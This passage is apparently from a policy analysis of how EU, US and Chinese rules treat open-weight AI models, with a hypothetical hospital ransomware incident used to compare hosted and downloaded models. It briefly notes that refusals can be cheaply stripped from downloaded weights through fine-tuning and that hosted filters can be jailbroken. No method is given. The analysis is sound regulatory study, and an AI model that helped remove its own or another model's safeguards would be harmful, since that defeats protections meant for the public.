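People who modify a model rarely take on duties of their own. The Commission treats them as providers if they significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and its indicative test is whether they used more than a third of the original training computation. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for training its largest Llama 3.1 model, so a third would be about 10 million. Nous Research used 2,086 chip-hours to turn that model into Hermes 3. Removing refusals can take even less, so someone who publishes an "uncensored"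 copy is far below the threshold, even though the change may increase the risk considerably. The Commission could still argue in a particular case that the change in systemic risk makes the modifier a provider, but it states in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### What the safety chapter requires before release

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the same four areas as DeepSeek's release policy, plus radiological and nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues noted reports that Mistral had committed to the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

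Before release, a signatory must:

- write a framework with measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached;
- test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be;
- decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak testing and for safeguards that people get around;
- give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report that justifies the decision and includes the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test.

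If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory may not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

The code has no separate rules for open weights, but several of its terms affect them more than hosted models. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes fine-tuning attacks, and developers must take their method of release into account. Trained refusals in a downloaded model could hardly meet that standard because they are easy to remove. The developer's report must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. In practice, an open-weight developer would have to show that the model is acceptable without its refusals, or that it still has a protection that is harder to remove, such as a lack of dangerous knowledge.

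The code also limits the problem of the rising baseline. A signatory can reduce some of its work if its model is no more capable than a "safe reference model", but a competitor's downloadable model doesn't automatically count as one. The reference model must either predate the code or have passed a full assessment, and the signatory must know enough about it to do such an assessment itself. This prevents one careless release from lowering the standard for everyone else. The rules on protecting weights from theft are looser. They don't apply to a model less capable than one already available to download, and they end when the developer publishes the weights.

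### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, developers have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after that cutoff, so the extension does not cover it.

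The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Enforcement is at an early stage, and the office has few people for the technical work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its model evaluation unit at 36.

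Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order could end access to a hosted model across Europe within hours, but for an open-weight model it could stop only the official download. The threat of a recall may still influence what an open-weight developer publishes, because a fine would cost it just as much as it would cost the developer of a hosted model.

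### One incident, hosted and downloaded

Suppose a gang uses a model with systemic risk to break into a hospital's network on 1 March and encrypts the patient records. Under the code, the developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The dates below are invented.

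| | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer finds out | Its monitoring flags the account on 4 March | Police find the weights on a seized computer and call on 20 June |
| First report due | 9 March | 25 June |
| What the gang typed and what the model answered | In the developer's logs | Known only if the gang kept records and the police share them |
| Which safeguard failed | The logs may show a jailbreak or a gap in a filter | The gang may have removed the refusals months earlier |
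| What the developer can do | Ban the account, change the filter, withdraw the model | Warn hospitals, stop the official download, change the next model |

Both developers can comply, because Samwald and colleagues require information only to the best of the developer's knowledge, and a developer can record what it doesn't know. But the second report comes more than three months later and gives the AI Office much less information. If the gang had used a renamed derivative, the developer might never have heard about the attack, and the five-day period might never have started.

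The code partly addresses this. Signatories have to look beyond their own service, for example at police and media reports, and make it easier for users and companies that modify the model to report incidents. Suggested methods include monitoring public forums, software libraries and known malware. A cloud company that rented the model to the gang might also have useful logs, but the code binds the developer and can only encourage the cloud company to share them. The monitoring duty ends when the developer retires the model from the market, but private copies can remain in use long after that.

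The developer of the downloaded model would also find it harder to resolve the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, including measures to reduce the related systemic risk. Until then, the developer has to update its report at least every four weeks. A host can show that it has repaired a filter, but a developer that can't repair the downloaded copies would have to persuade the AI Office that issuing warnings and ending downloads were enough.

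### Federal policy in the United States

The United States considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided to wait. In an executive order, President Biden had directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the question. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and restrict access to weights only if the risks grew. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the report is now mainly of historical interest.

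*America's AI Action Plan* (2025) changed the emphasis from monitoring open models to promoting them. It argued that start-ups need models that don't tie them to one supplier, that some businesses and agencies can't send sensitive data to an outside company, and that American open models could become a worldwide standard. It also gave the NTIA the new task of helping smaller businesses adopt open models. The plan set no safety conditions for publishing weights.

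Federal safety commitments came later and are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

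These commitments concern how a company is run, so a developer can still meet them after publishing a model. An auditor can examine how OpenAI decided to release a set of weights without needing control over any of the copies. The six include several companies that publish weights, but not Amazon, the maker of Ergo, or any Chinese developer.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

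- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

A regulator can fully block an open-weight model only before its release, so Schiff's approval requirement would suit such models better than a later ban, though it would also delay harmless ones while the regulator decided. Liability could be hard to assign because a court would have to decide whether a harmful action came from the developer's model or from someone's later changes to it. Congress could still amend all three proposals, including how they treat published weights.

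Other members of Congress are more concerned with who uses Chinese models than with how developers release them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. Such a ban can still work after a model is released, because it binds identifiable contractors and operators. It would not affect a criminal with a private copy, and it would apply to Chinese models regardless of how carefully they were trained.

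### State laws

State law is stricter than federal policy, and three states have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Start | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register and publish a safety framework | 72 hours |
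| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 | – |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois details come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law does not exempt open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which covers both public downloads and hosted services. A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model, which is equally feasible for either kind of release.

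The law's thresholds exclude many publishers of open weights. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold and about 30 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek V3. Its heavier duties, like New York's, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company could publish a very capable model, or a version of someone else's with the refusals removed, without having to write a safety framework.

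California would also be unlikely to require a report on the hypothetical hospital attack. Misuse of that kind generally counts as a critical incident only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Unauthorised access to the weights that leads to death or injury is also reportable, but that category serves no purpose once the developer has authorised everyone to download them.

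### China

China's main rules, the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, apply to open and closed models alike, as Özcan and colleagues observe, but only when someone offers a service to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. A company that hosts DeepSeek's weights for Chinese users can do all of this. The rules don't apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, and they have little effect on someone abroad who runs a downloaded copy.

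The rules also focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangerous abilities. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that developers build some political control into the models before release, so the released weights include it.

Webster is certain that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials didn't consider those models an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster sees a tension between these goals that the government has not resolved. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because the strongest models need expensive hardware and the state already monitors its internet closely. He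 thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely cause. Meinhardt and colleagues also warned in 2025 that official support for open models might not last.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, the source of DeepSeek's red lines, addresses dangerous abilities more directly. It is not a law and no regulator enforces it, so it applies only to developers that adopt it. Because the framework accounts for where a model runs, the same weights could be acceptable on a monitored service but not as a download.

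Trade law may instead place a binding check on publication. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, saying that one aim was to prevent misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

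Read literally, the draft would not affect weights that are already public, but it could require a licence for a new model that uses a listed technology. It would therefore be stricter with downloads than with hosted access, the opposite of the EU's paperwork exemption. Licensing would also let officials act while they can still prevent copies from spreading, although they might use it to protect a commercial lead as readily as to prevent harm. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.
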